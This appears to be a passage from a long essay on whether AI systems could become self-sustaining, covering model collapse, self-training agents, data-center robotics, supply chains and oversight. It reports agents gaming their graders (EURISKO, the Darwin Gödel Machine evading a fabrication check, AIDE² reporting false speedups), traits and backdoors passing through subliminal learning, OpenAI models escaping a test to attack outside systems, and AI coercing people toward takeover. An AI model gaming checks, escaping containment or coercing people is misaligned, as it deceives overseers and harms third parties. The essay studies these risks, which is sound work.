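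With a million answers instead of ten, chance alone would take far longer to remove cocoa. But developers can also lower a setting called temperature, which makes a model choose its likeliest answers more often. At a temperature of one-half, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Cocoa's share then falls in one generation to 0.2² / (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 10.5%. If every model does this, cocoa almost disappears in three generations, even if each one learns perfectly from unlimited data:

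| Source of the answers | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| First model | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Second model | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| Third model | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.06% |

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported the classic experiments in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Models trained on earlier models' outputs increasingly repeated common patterns and lost the rare ones. The team also analyzed a bell curve that each generation refits to samples from the last. The curve's width shrinks to zero, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes the result.

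Early studies largely assumed that each generation's data would replace the previous data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that it is more realistic to assume data accumulate. Its experiments confirmed that replacement leads toward collapse, but models avoided collapse when synthetic data were added to the original human data. This held for models of several sizes and designs.

The drinks example shows why keeping some human data helps. If people still supplied half of every training set, cocoa could never fall below 10% of the data. If they supplied only 1%, cocoa could fall to 0.2% but would not vanish. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse follows when generated data replaces all real data, and reports that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

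Other results sound much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the benefit of keeping human data, because "collapse" can mean either that a model stops improving or that it gets steadily worse, and the first can happen without the second. The order of training matters too. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) gives the exact condition under which training in two stages, one of them on real data, beats training on the same real data alone. That condition is for a simple statistical model, so a lab could not apply it directly to a language model.

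A lab can also filter synthetic data with a checker. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), whether this helps depends on the amount of data, the checker's bias and how much it rejects. A checker works well for arithmetic because it can reject wrong sums. It is less useful for answers about drinks, because no single answer is wrong, and rejecting answers about tea cannot bring back cocoa once no model produces it any more.

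*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model in which generations of networks that learn from one another's data can settle on a stable, structured dataset. These networks are much simpler than language models, but the result is a reason to doubt that repeatedly training models on each other's data always leads to collapse.

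### Traits that pass through unrelated data

While collapse is about what a lineage loses, experiments on "subliminal learning" have found that models can also pass on traits that nobody put in the data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, build on the original discovery by Cloud and colleagues. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls.
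2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and remove any output that refers to owls.
3. They train a student, which starts from the same weights as the teacher, on the numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal, and it names owls more often than before.

Blank and colleagues explain how this can happen. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student that learns to predict those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also affects what it writes about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it produced numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the shift without giving the instruction, the student still acquired the preference. The same direction means something different in a model with other weights, which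 would explain why the effect rarely transfers between unrelated models.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier studies also transferred capabilities and backdoors this way. Backdoors are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off.

The effect is fragile, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. When the addition was a suitable size, the share of a student's answers about favorite animals that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the opening instructions that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

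A lab that trains a successor from new random weights would therefore probably not pass on traits through this channel. The risk is greater when a lab makes several models from one base. Even then, Xie and Hu point out that the studies cover a single round of distillation, and they suggest investigating whether traits last through many rounds. The answer would also be relevant to whether a series of models counts as one continuing system.

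A model can pass on a trait even without writing any of the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects the examples from existing data that best agree with a teacher's bias. A lab that uses a model to choose among human-written documents could pass on that model's biases in the same way. Checking the documents one by one might reveal nothing wrong, so the lab would have to test the trained student model.

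### Systems that train or rewrite themselves

Several research systems have joined these steps into a loop that runs without a person in each round. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. A Challenger writes mathematics questions, and a Solver answers each of them ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the answer key. If *p* is the share of answers that match the key, the Challenger earns this reward, less a penalty for repetitive questions:

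reward = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

The Challenger earns 1 for a question if the Solver's ten answers split evenly, but only 0.2 if nine of them agree. It therefore learns to write questions at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of its answers matched the key, and the cycle repeats.

After three rounds of training, a model with 4 billion weights had raised its average on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1, and on general reasoning tests from 26.3 to 31.2. A fourth round lowered the mathematics average to 46.5. The answer key had become less accurate over the first three rounds. Judged against answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, it was 79% correct in the first round and 63% in the third, partly because the questions got harder. Since test scores kept rising for a while as the key got worse, wrong answers may not fully explain the later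 drop.

R-Zero changes a model's weights and the questions it trains on, but not the reward formula or the training method. SEAL, a system by Zweiger and colleagues, gives the model some control over the method. The model reads a passage, writes study notes and trains on them. In some tasks it also chooses settings such as the learning rate. SEAL then rewards the notes that most improve the model's answers to questions about the passage.

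| What the model trained on | Correct answers without seeing the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL's training | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a stronger model | 46.3% |
| Notes it wrote after SEAL's training | 47.0% |

On a small set of visual puzzles, the share of the SEAL model's training plans that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%, although a plan designed by people reached 100%. The questions and their reference answers came from outside the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL also keeps a fixed template for the model's notes and a fixed rule for updating its weights. The model gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to maintain itself.

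In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite the program around its model, including its tools and its way of working through a problem. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. The agent read the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. Success rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The model's weights, the tests and the rules for choosing agents stayed fixed.

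Part of the gain came from improving the agent that does the rewriting. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese article on such systems, reports that the SWE-bench score reached only 39% when that agent stayed the same. The improved program also worked with a newer model than the one used in the search. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19% to 59.5%. A later model can thus benefit from improved code without learning from its predecessor's outputs.

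In July 2026, the startup Weco introduced AIDE², in which one agent rewrites the code of another agent that does machine-learning research. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the system ran unattended for eight days and 100 rounds, rejecting about 90% of the proposed changes and keeping seven successively better versions. The final version beat a hand-tuned version on three tests that the system had not seen. Each round had a fixed computing budget, and the agents could not see the scores that decided which versions were kept. Weco also had the improved agent do the rewriting. This produced good results sooner, but the best result was no better, so Weco did not claim to have made a stronger improver.

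### Standards that a model does not set

R-Zero's early gains show that a model can improve for a while using a standard it supplies itself. But Huang and colleagues needed outside tests to discover that the fourth round had made the model worse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* identifies unreliable internal feedback as the main bottleneck in self-improvement. Models usually stop improving their own text after a few rounds of revision, and they often fail to correct a mistake even when shown where it is.

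A system that can influence its own score may also learn to inflate it. Huxiu describes an early case from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to invent and rate its own rules. One rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something, and its rating rose almost to the maximum. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes evaded a check for made-up statements instead of making fewer of them, and an early version of AIDE² reported false speedups. These cases are good reasons to prevent a model from accessing its grader.

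Other self-training systems rely on different external resources. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets and solves coding tasks, and the system checks the answers by running the code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses no human-written questions but depends on an external search environment. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with no checkable answer by training a judge along with the task-setter and solver. It starts from a predefined set of preferences between answers.

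A standard outside the model can still be part of a larger system that maintains it. Similarly, a cell's enzymes do not determine whether they work. Closure depends on what renews each standard.

| Standard | What people do for it now | Whether a machine system could maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or running program | Write it, and choose what to prove or build | Yes, if it could also replace the computers |
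| Test with an answer key | Write new tasks when the old ones wear out | Partly, where something else can check the answers |
| Human judgment | Give new opinions as their needs change | No, though it could keep a record of old opinions |
| The physical world | Choose what to measure, and build and repair the instruments | Yes, if robots could do the repairs |

A proof checker is the easiest of these to maintain, because its files do not wear out and a machine can test a new copy on old proofs. But the checker can only establish whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem was worth proving.

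Tests stop being useful when models have solved nearly all the tasks or have seen the answers in training. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench has probably entered models' training data. Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting a model write its own test questions while it can still see the passage. The software lineage would then renew its own tests. This could also bring back R-Zero's problem of a faulty answer key, although being able to consult the passage should help.

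Only people can provide new human judgments, so a lab needs people if it wants its models to be useful to them. A machine system with no people would not have that aim. It could preserve the existing archive of human text by copying it, and collect new data with sensors and experiments. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* suggests that models may need fresh real data in every generation. That data need not be human writing if the models run mines and factories.

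Such a system would still need a way to tell a good successor from a bad one. It could test whether the successor kept the mines and factories working. The Darwin Gödel Machine already applies a very small test of this kind, because it discards any new agent that can no longer edit code and so could not produce further agents. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote that rule, and the agents cannot change it. An agent that fails the test also does no harm to the chips it runs on, because people maintain them either way.

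## Data centers, power and chips

People have to maintain a long chain of equipment to keep a model running. Servers need electricity, cooling and a network. When their chips wear out, the replacements come from a factory, which gets its own machines and materials from other factories and from mines. AI now contributes at several points along this chain, but much of its work is optimization, which gets more out of existing equipment, rather than maintenance, which keeps equipment working or replaces it. A bus company with a better timetable can carry the same passengers in fewer buses, but the brakes still wear out. Optimization is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine system to be closed.

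### Servers and networks

AI agents already help find faults in data centers. NVIDIA (2026) describes a team of agents that it built for its own computing clusters. When a training job slows down, the cause may lie in the chips, the network or the software that schedules jobs, and engineers often have to check several dashboards to find it. The agents each cover one of these areas, compare what they find and recommend a fix in a chat window. NVIDIA found that engineers trusted the agents more when the agents could investigate but not change anything, and engineers still review the evidence before acting. The agents use NVIDIA's own open models, which run on the company's premises, so models are helping to diagnose the kind of machine that runs them. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes a similar read-only system that will advise data-center staff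 about power and cooling.

Someone then has to carry out the repair. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, explain how technicians at Microsoft deal with a network link that fails or keeps cutting out:

1. They unplug the transceiver, a small device that sends and receives data through the cable, wait a few seconds and plug it back in. This works surprisingly often.
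2. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the optical fiber, then inspect both for dirt.
3. If that doesn't help, they replace the transceiver and eventually the cable.
4. As a last resort, they replace the network card or switch at the end of the link.

A repair usually took days in 2024, or hours if it was urgent. Hong and colleagues built robots for the first two steps. One reaches between the cables and pulls out the transceiver. Another detaches the fiber, cleans it and photographs the end. It checks eight strands in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If it can't clean the fiber, it calls for human help.

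The same paper defines five levels of automation, from Level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to Level 4, where machines do every repair without supervision. Hong and colleagues were working mainly on Levels 1 and 2, and thought it would be many years before a whole data center could maintain itself.

Meta's more recent trials are also at about Level 2. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED, says a pair of two-armed robots has been swapping network cables at a data center in Iowa since June 2025. They are still slower than technicians and work under supervision. Other machines restart servers or unplug and reinsert components. One Meta worker thought a successful cable robot could take over as much as 80% of the work in some jobs. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of NVIDIA's GB300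 systems, which NVIDIA's agents help to diagnose. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

Robots have other jobs at data centers. Fortune reported in March 2026 that AI companies were eager to buy four-legged robots that patrol the grounds and send back video. The patrols protect the equipment but don't repair it. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) describes robots that drill into floor slabs during construction, which helps make a new part of the system.

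A robot that reinserts a transceiver renews a constraint in a small way, because it restores a link that had stopped working. Installing a spare does this too, but the spare comes from a factory, like the replacement leg for Schwitzgebel's robot. The repair robots also wear out, and someone has to repair them. Hong and colleagues prefer small robots with many parts in common, partly because they are easier to repair.

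### Cooling

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and they shut down or fail if the heat stays in the building. For years, AI has controlled some of the equipment that removes it. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe an early system at Google. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It rejects settings if its predictions are too uncertain or if they break the operators' safety limits, then sends the best remaining ones to the building, where a local system checks them again. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. The system learned, for example, to use winter weather to make colder water.

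Other operators may save less. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the best-known figure is still Google's 2016 report of cutting cooling energy by up to 40%, and warns that such figures may not show what others can expect. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics have questioned whether anyone could reproduce the 40% result. It also cites savings of 14–21% from a newer AI system in a working data center. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real buildings.

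Data centers do not need AI to control their cooling, though cooling control can look like maintenance because the chips would soon fail without it. Google's operators can turn the AI off at any time, and the building goes back to ordinary rules that keep it cool but use more energy. Whether the AI is on or off, a technician has to fix a pump with a worn bearing.

### AlphaEvolve

Google has also used AI to improve its software and chips. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent based on Google's Gemini models. The models propose changes to a program, automated tests score the results, and the most promising versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and *AlphaEvolve* (2026) report several results from Google's own computing systems.

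| What AlphaEvolve improved | Result | Effect on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, on average | Existing machines do more work |
| A routine for multiplying matrices in Gemini | Runs 23% faster and cuts Gemini's training time by 1% | Existing chips finish sooner |
| The way a Google database reorganizes its files | Writes 20% less data to storage for each request | Existing storage has less work to do |
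| A circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs | Needs fewer bits to do the same calculation | New chips include the change |

The scheduling gain comes from what VentureBeat calls "stranded resources." A machine may run out of memory while its processors are partly idle, and a better choice of jobs uses more of this spare capacity. At Google's scale, 0.7% is a lot of computing, but it is small compared with the capacity lost each year as chips wear out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, last about five to seven years. If Google's machines last that long and their ages are evenly spread, 14–20% of them wear out each year. Without replacements, Google would lose 0.7% of its capacity in 13 to 18 days, so the one-time gain from better scheduling would offset about two weeks of wear.

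Another limit is that speeding up the matrix routine by 23% cut training time by only 1%, because the routine took up only about 5% of that time. The new routine counts as a renewed part of the training code, so it is further evidence for the code-and-weights loop, but it doesn't repair or replace the chips that run it.

Some optimizations make equipment last longer. Flash storage wears out as computers write to it, so writing 20% less would lengthen its life wherever the database uses flash. But someone would still have to replace the flash eventually.

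The best example of AI helping to renew hardware is AlphaEvolve's removal of unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices. VentureBeat reports that TPU designers checked the result. By May 2026, the change was part of the next generation of TPUs, and AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing them. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, called this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies."

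A chip's design constrains its manufacture, because it determines what the factory makes and stays the same from one wafer to the next. Chips run Gemini, Gemini helps improve the design, and a factory uses the design to make chips that can run later versions of Gemini. The chips and the software lineage now help produce each other, as a closed machine system would require. However, Google could put the old circuit back and have a chip that worked almost as well, whereas a cell that lost the gene for an enzyme could make no more of that enzyme once its remaining messenger RNA had broken down.

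### Power, chip factories and mines

Farther back in the supply chain, AI mostly contributes calculations. A grid operator has to decide how much each power plant should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network for this problem, raising the share of cases in which the network found a workable answer from 14% to over 88%. Such improvements could make a grid cheaper to run. But as AI Impacts points out, people run the power plants, replace the many parts that break, and help make the replacements.

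Chip factories are similar. Substrate, a chipmaking company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto wafers, run several times faster. Faster simulations help engineers design the process but don't keep the factory running. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories and that people stay mainly because the machines sometimes need fixing, though he says he doesn't know the industry well. The factories also depend on equipment and materials from elsewhere. AI Impacts describes a supply chain in which only a few companies can do each step, often in different parts of the world. The chain begins with mines, including specialized ones that supply quartz pure enough for making chips.

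The rapid growth of data centers has increased demand for workers. TechRepublic reports that Meta, the company testing robot technicians, has started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Cotra has suggested a research project to map the whole chain, including how much of the physical work machines do at power plants and at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Until someone does this, estimates of how close the machine system is to closure will depend heavily on judgment.

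### Cotra's milestones

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient when it could keep making copies of itself even if every human died. Such an AI would have to do the work at each of these links. She suggests in Planned Obsolescence that it might begin by distilling itself into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the chips it already has. Later it would need new mines, factories and power plants. To keep growing, it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect itself from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

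Later in 2026, Cotra proposed three more general milestones for automation in any industry:

1. Adequacy: without people, the machines could still produce something.
2. Parity: losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would.
3. Supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

Cotra uses farming to explain the difference between an industry that depends almost completely on machines and one that machines could run alone. If farmers lost all their machines, output would probably fall by well over 90%. If the farmers were gone, it would fall by 100%, because tractors can't farm by themselves. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farmers and machines depend on each other.

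She applies the milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy. She expects that once AI reaches supremacy in research, it will learn physical skills from far less data than it needs today, and that production will follow as companies deploy it and build more robots. A machine system without people would need at least adequacy in production to be closed.

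### Hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee agree in their debate that AI might soon be intelligent enough to be self-sufficient, but they disagree about the physical work. Cotra says self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and thinks it more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee often draws on his reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote about sidewalk robots that delivered lunch at a university. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon. He suspects that low profits and the need for repairs and human help held them back more than any missing invention.

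He is also skeptical about robot hands. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely, while robots still have trouble picking things up without crushing them. Collier mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the data to learn from because engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what human hands feel. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar because their cameras are worse than human eyes. Cotra suspects that robots' main problem is a lack of intelligence rather than poor hands, but she wants to learn more about their physical limits.

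Lee suggests redesigning machines with bigger knobs to get around the problem. Some companies have begun to make similar changes. In 2025, Robotics and Automation News reported that SoftBank had developed a server rack without cables so that robots could install and replace servers more easily. Robots' weak hands may therefore matter less in new data centers, where the owner controls the design, than in older buildings, mines and power plants.

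Repairs are a harder problem. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. How much this matters depends on the number of robots. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra uses, and double their output every year. After *n* years they will have made:

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total passes 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the 14th and a billion in the 17th. Cotra thinks millions of robots could sustain an AI population of reasonable size, while Lee thinks it would take 100 million to a billion. At this growth rate, the total would reach Cotra's figure within ten years, but not Lee's. Lee also thinks the growth he would extrapolate from hasn't begun, because nobody has built a humanoid robot good enough to replace a person.

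These totals assume that no robot wears out. If each robot lasted a year, about 5 million would be working in the tenth year instead of 10 million. If each lasted a week, the number would be about 100,000.

Robots could keep one another repaired only if the repairs took less work than the robots could provide. If a robot works for 40 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot 10 hours, a quarter of all their work goes into repairs. If each repair takes 50 hours, they can't keep up even if they do nothing else. A robot between these extremes could be good enough for a self-sufficient system but too expensive for a company to buy. Lee's argument about cost is therefore a better reason to expect delay than to think self-sufficient AI is impossible.

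### Knowledge, scattered jobs and profit

Even good robots would need to know how to run a chip factory. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that skilled workers have it but nobody has written it down. For example, one worker in Taiwan may know that a certain machine needs particular settings to prevent a certain fault. AI Impacts similarly notes that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organizations have struggled to copy it.

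Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first reply is stronger. Lee's example has everyone vanish at once, but a gradual handover would give AI years to learn from the people it replaced. Trial and error could be slow in a chip factory, because making a chip takes months. If it took three months to see the result of each change, 20 changes in sequence would take five years. Engineers can shorten this by running tests in parallel and measuring wafers partway through, but the work is still much slower than debugging software, where Claude needed about two hours to find the setting that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs.

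Lee also points to the many physical jobs that people do in different places, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables or crawling through narrow spaces to connect them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this kind of work, just as language models learned many kinds of intellectual work at about the same time. Lee expects companies to keep buying simpler, cheaper robots that do most of a job, with a person nearby to carry parts or make repairs. He would take rapid growth in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong.

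Data centers seem to be moving toward specialized robots so far, as Lee expects. Data Center Dynamics quotes Microsoft's robotics team as rejecting both the humanoid form and hand-like grippers for most data-center tasks, and Meta is also testing specialized machines. However, a data center has thousands of similar racks, which give specialized robots plenty of work. They make less sense for a job that comes up once a year at a remote power station, where general-purpose robots would be most useful.

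Collier and Cotra both argue that profit could speed up automation. Cotra says AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, which gives chipmakers a strong reason to build more factories and automate them. She thinks that if other suppliers are slow to automate, AI companies can try to do the work themselves. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he doubts that replacing workers in an existing factory would make it much faster. If it didn't, the company would save only the workers' wages.

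A company has less financial reason to automate the last part of a job. If robots do 99% of the work and one cheap employee does the rest, automating the last 1% may not be worth the engineers' pay. But self-sufficient AI would need all of the work automated. Cotra's argument about profit is convincing for expensive bottlenecks such as chipmaking, but much less so for thousands of small jobs that people already do cheaply.

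### Routes without humanoid robots

Cotra thinks AI could be self-sufficient without humanoid robots. An extremely intelligent AI might direct people and robots in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that an AI population might eventually run on something like bacteria, which could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such a system would need no chip factories and might avoid most of Lee's objections.

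Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Airplanes surpass birds in some ways, yet engineers are far from building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Robots built from steel and plastic might likewise never match a hand that heals after a cut.

This route is the hardest part of Cotra's forecast to test, because counting robots and measuring their hands would reveal little about it. She argues mainly that nobody can confidently give it a very low probability. That is a fair reason to keep some chance of an early surprise, but weak support for thinking one likely within ten years.

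### AI that directs human workers

AI could also stop needing human expertise before it stops needing manual labor. Cotra describes a weaker milestone in which a small number of unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions from AI models, which would have the knowledge that specialists in chip factories have now. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

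Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra suggests thousands, provided that millions of robots did most of the work. Lee estimates tens of millions, because the remaining jobs, such as freeing a stuck robot at a mine in Chile, are in so many different places.

Suppose there are 100,000 sites, and each needs a person for ten minutes a day. The work adds up to about 2,000 eight-hour shifts a day, which fits Cotra's estimate. But if the sites are too far apart for anyone to cover more than one, the system needs 100,000 people, most of whom spend nearly all day waiting. Better robots would reduce the work at each site, but the number of people would not fall until some sites needed nobody or one person could cover several.

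Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants to track this number because it affects the risk of an AI takeover. If AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might be able to coerce or recruit enough of them. AI Impacts argues that coercing or recruiting everyone who has the relevant skills today would be much harder, because they are spread across the world.

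## What people still supply and whether partial closure counts

A closed system can still need outside help, as a mammal does when it eats plants it didn't grow. Whether people's work counts against closure therefore depends on the kind of help they give as well as the number of people needed.

### Resources, working parts and outside makers

A resource is something a system takes in and uses up, as a body uses up sugar. A working part is a constraint in the closed set, so it helps to maintain other members and gets direct help from some of them. An outside maker is a constraint that the system relies on but does not maintain, like the machinist in the workshop with the lathe. Two questions are enough to sort most human contributions:

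1. Does the process use up the contribution? If so, it is a resource.
2. If not, does something in the system directly renew whatever makes the contribution useful? If so, the contributor is a working part. If not, they are an outside maker.

One person can make several contributions, and the answers depend on which system is in question.

| Contribution | What renews it | In the lab system | In the machine system |
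|---|---|---|---|
| A technician's knowledge of the server racks | The lab's training | Working part | Outside maker |
| A research director's judgment | Results, colleagues and an earlier career | Working part, at least partly | Outside maker |
| A customer's payment | The customer's income | Resource | Resource |
| A customer's opinion of the answers | The customer's own needs | Outside maker | Outside maker |

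Replacing a transceiver uses up a spare but not the technician's skill. The lab taught the technician how its racks are laid out, but it did not produce their eyesight or grip. Direct dependence requires only that one relevant aspect of the technician depend on the lab, and their knowledge of the racks does, so they still qualify as a working part of the lab.

The machine system excludes people, so the same technician is an outside maker. Cotra's workers with cameras and earpieces are harder to classify. If AI models supply all the expertise these workers use, the models directly renew what makes the workers useful, and the literal definition counts the workers as working parts. A system that ran on such workers could be closed, but it would no longer exclude people.

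A research director's judgment guides months of experiments and persists after they end. New results keep it up to date, and models now write many of the reports on those results. Taken literally, the definition would therefore include the director in the software lineage too. But a director who moved to a rival would probably keep most of this judgment for a year or more without the lab renewing it, so the lab maintains only part of the judgment it uses.

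Paying customers supply money and sometimes ratings of the model's answers, which the lab can use to build graders. The lab doesn't produce the needs behind those ratings. A daily habit of using the model is a borderline case, because using the model sustains the habit.

### Money

The models' own contribution to research is expensive. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. The computing may cost OpenAI less than that, but OpenAI can't sell customers the capacity its researchers are using.

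Suppose a lab has $12 billion in the bank, spends $2 billion a month and takes in $1.5 billion a month from customers. It can operate for 24 months without new investment. If every customer left, it would run out of money in six months, long before most of its chips wore out.

Needing revenue doesn't count against closure, since animals have to keep finding food. The comparison to some extent supports calling the lab self-producing, because the models do the work that customers pay for. Investors' money is different because it depends on what people expect the lab to become, and it can stop while the models are working as well as ever.

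One outsider can also hold several of these roles. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Amazon as both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing. Amazon was also reportedly the company that found a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models, and that discovery led the US government to act against Anthropic's models.

### Permission and the power to stop

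On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic said in a statement that its other models were not affected (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

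Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a second letter, on June 26, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls at the end of June. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

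The order didn't damage the weights, the code or the chips, but it shows that a lab can lose the use of a model in an afternoon because of a constraint it doesn't control. Anthropic did help to get the permission back. In a letter described in Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the Commerce Secretary noted that the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, also sued to overturn the order. But the government's decision came after anything Anthropic did, so the permission depends directly on the government, which is an outside maker, and only indirectly on Anthropic.

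Before June 12, Anthropic needed no license to offer its models, so it was fair to describe permission as the absence of a ban rather than a constraint. The absence of antibiotics, similarly, is not one of a bacterium's parts. That description is less accurate if the Center for American Progress is right that the June order helped turn a voluntary framework into de facto licensing, because someone has to issue a license and can later withdraw it.

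OpenAI itself decided to pause some of its AI training. In July, its models had escaped from a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of models and data that would help them complete the test. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI developers will have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime."

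On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that ran software for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Other research continued, some of it under new controls. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, and the company acknowledged great cost and delays.

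A second pause lasted longer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September and expected to have to do so again. On October 23 the company said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

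Models now help people decide when to halt AI work. In the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which examine what the model did. If a serious security breach looks likely, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to halt the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

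The power to stop is a working part of the lab system because it steers training without being used up, and the lab's own staff and models maintain it. In the software lineage, it is still mostly an outside constraint, because if the staff left, the detectors could keep sending alerts but nobody would answer them.

### Vitamins, symbionts and viruses

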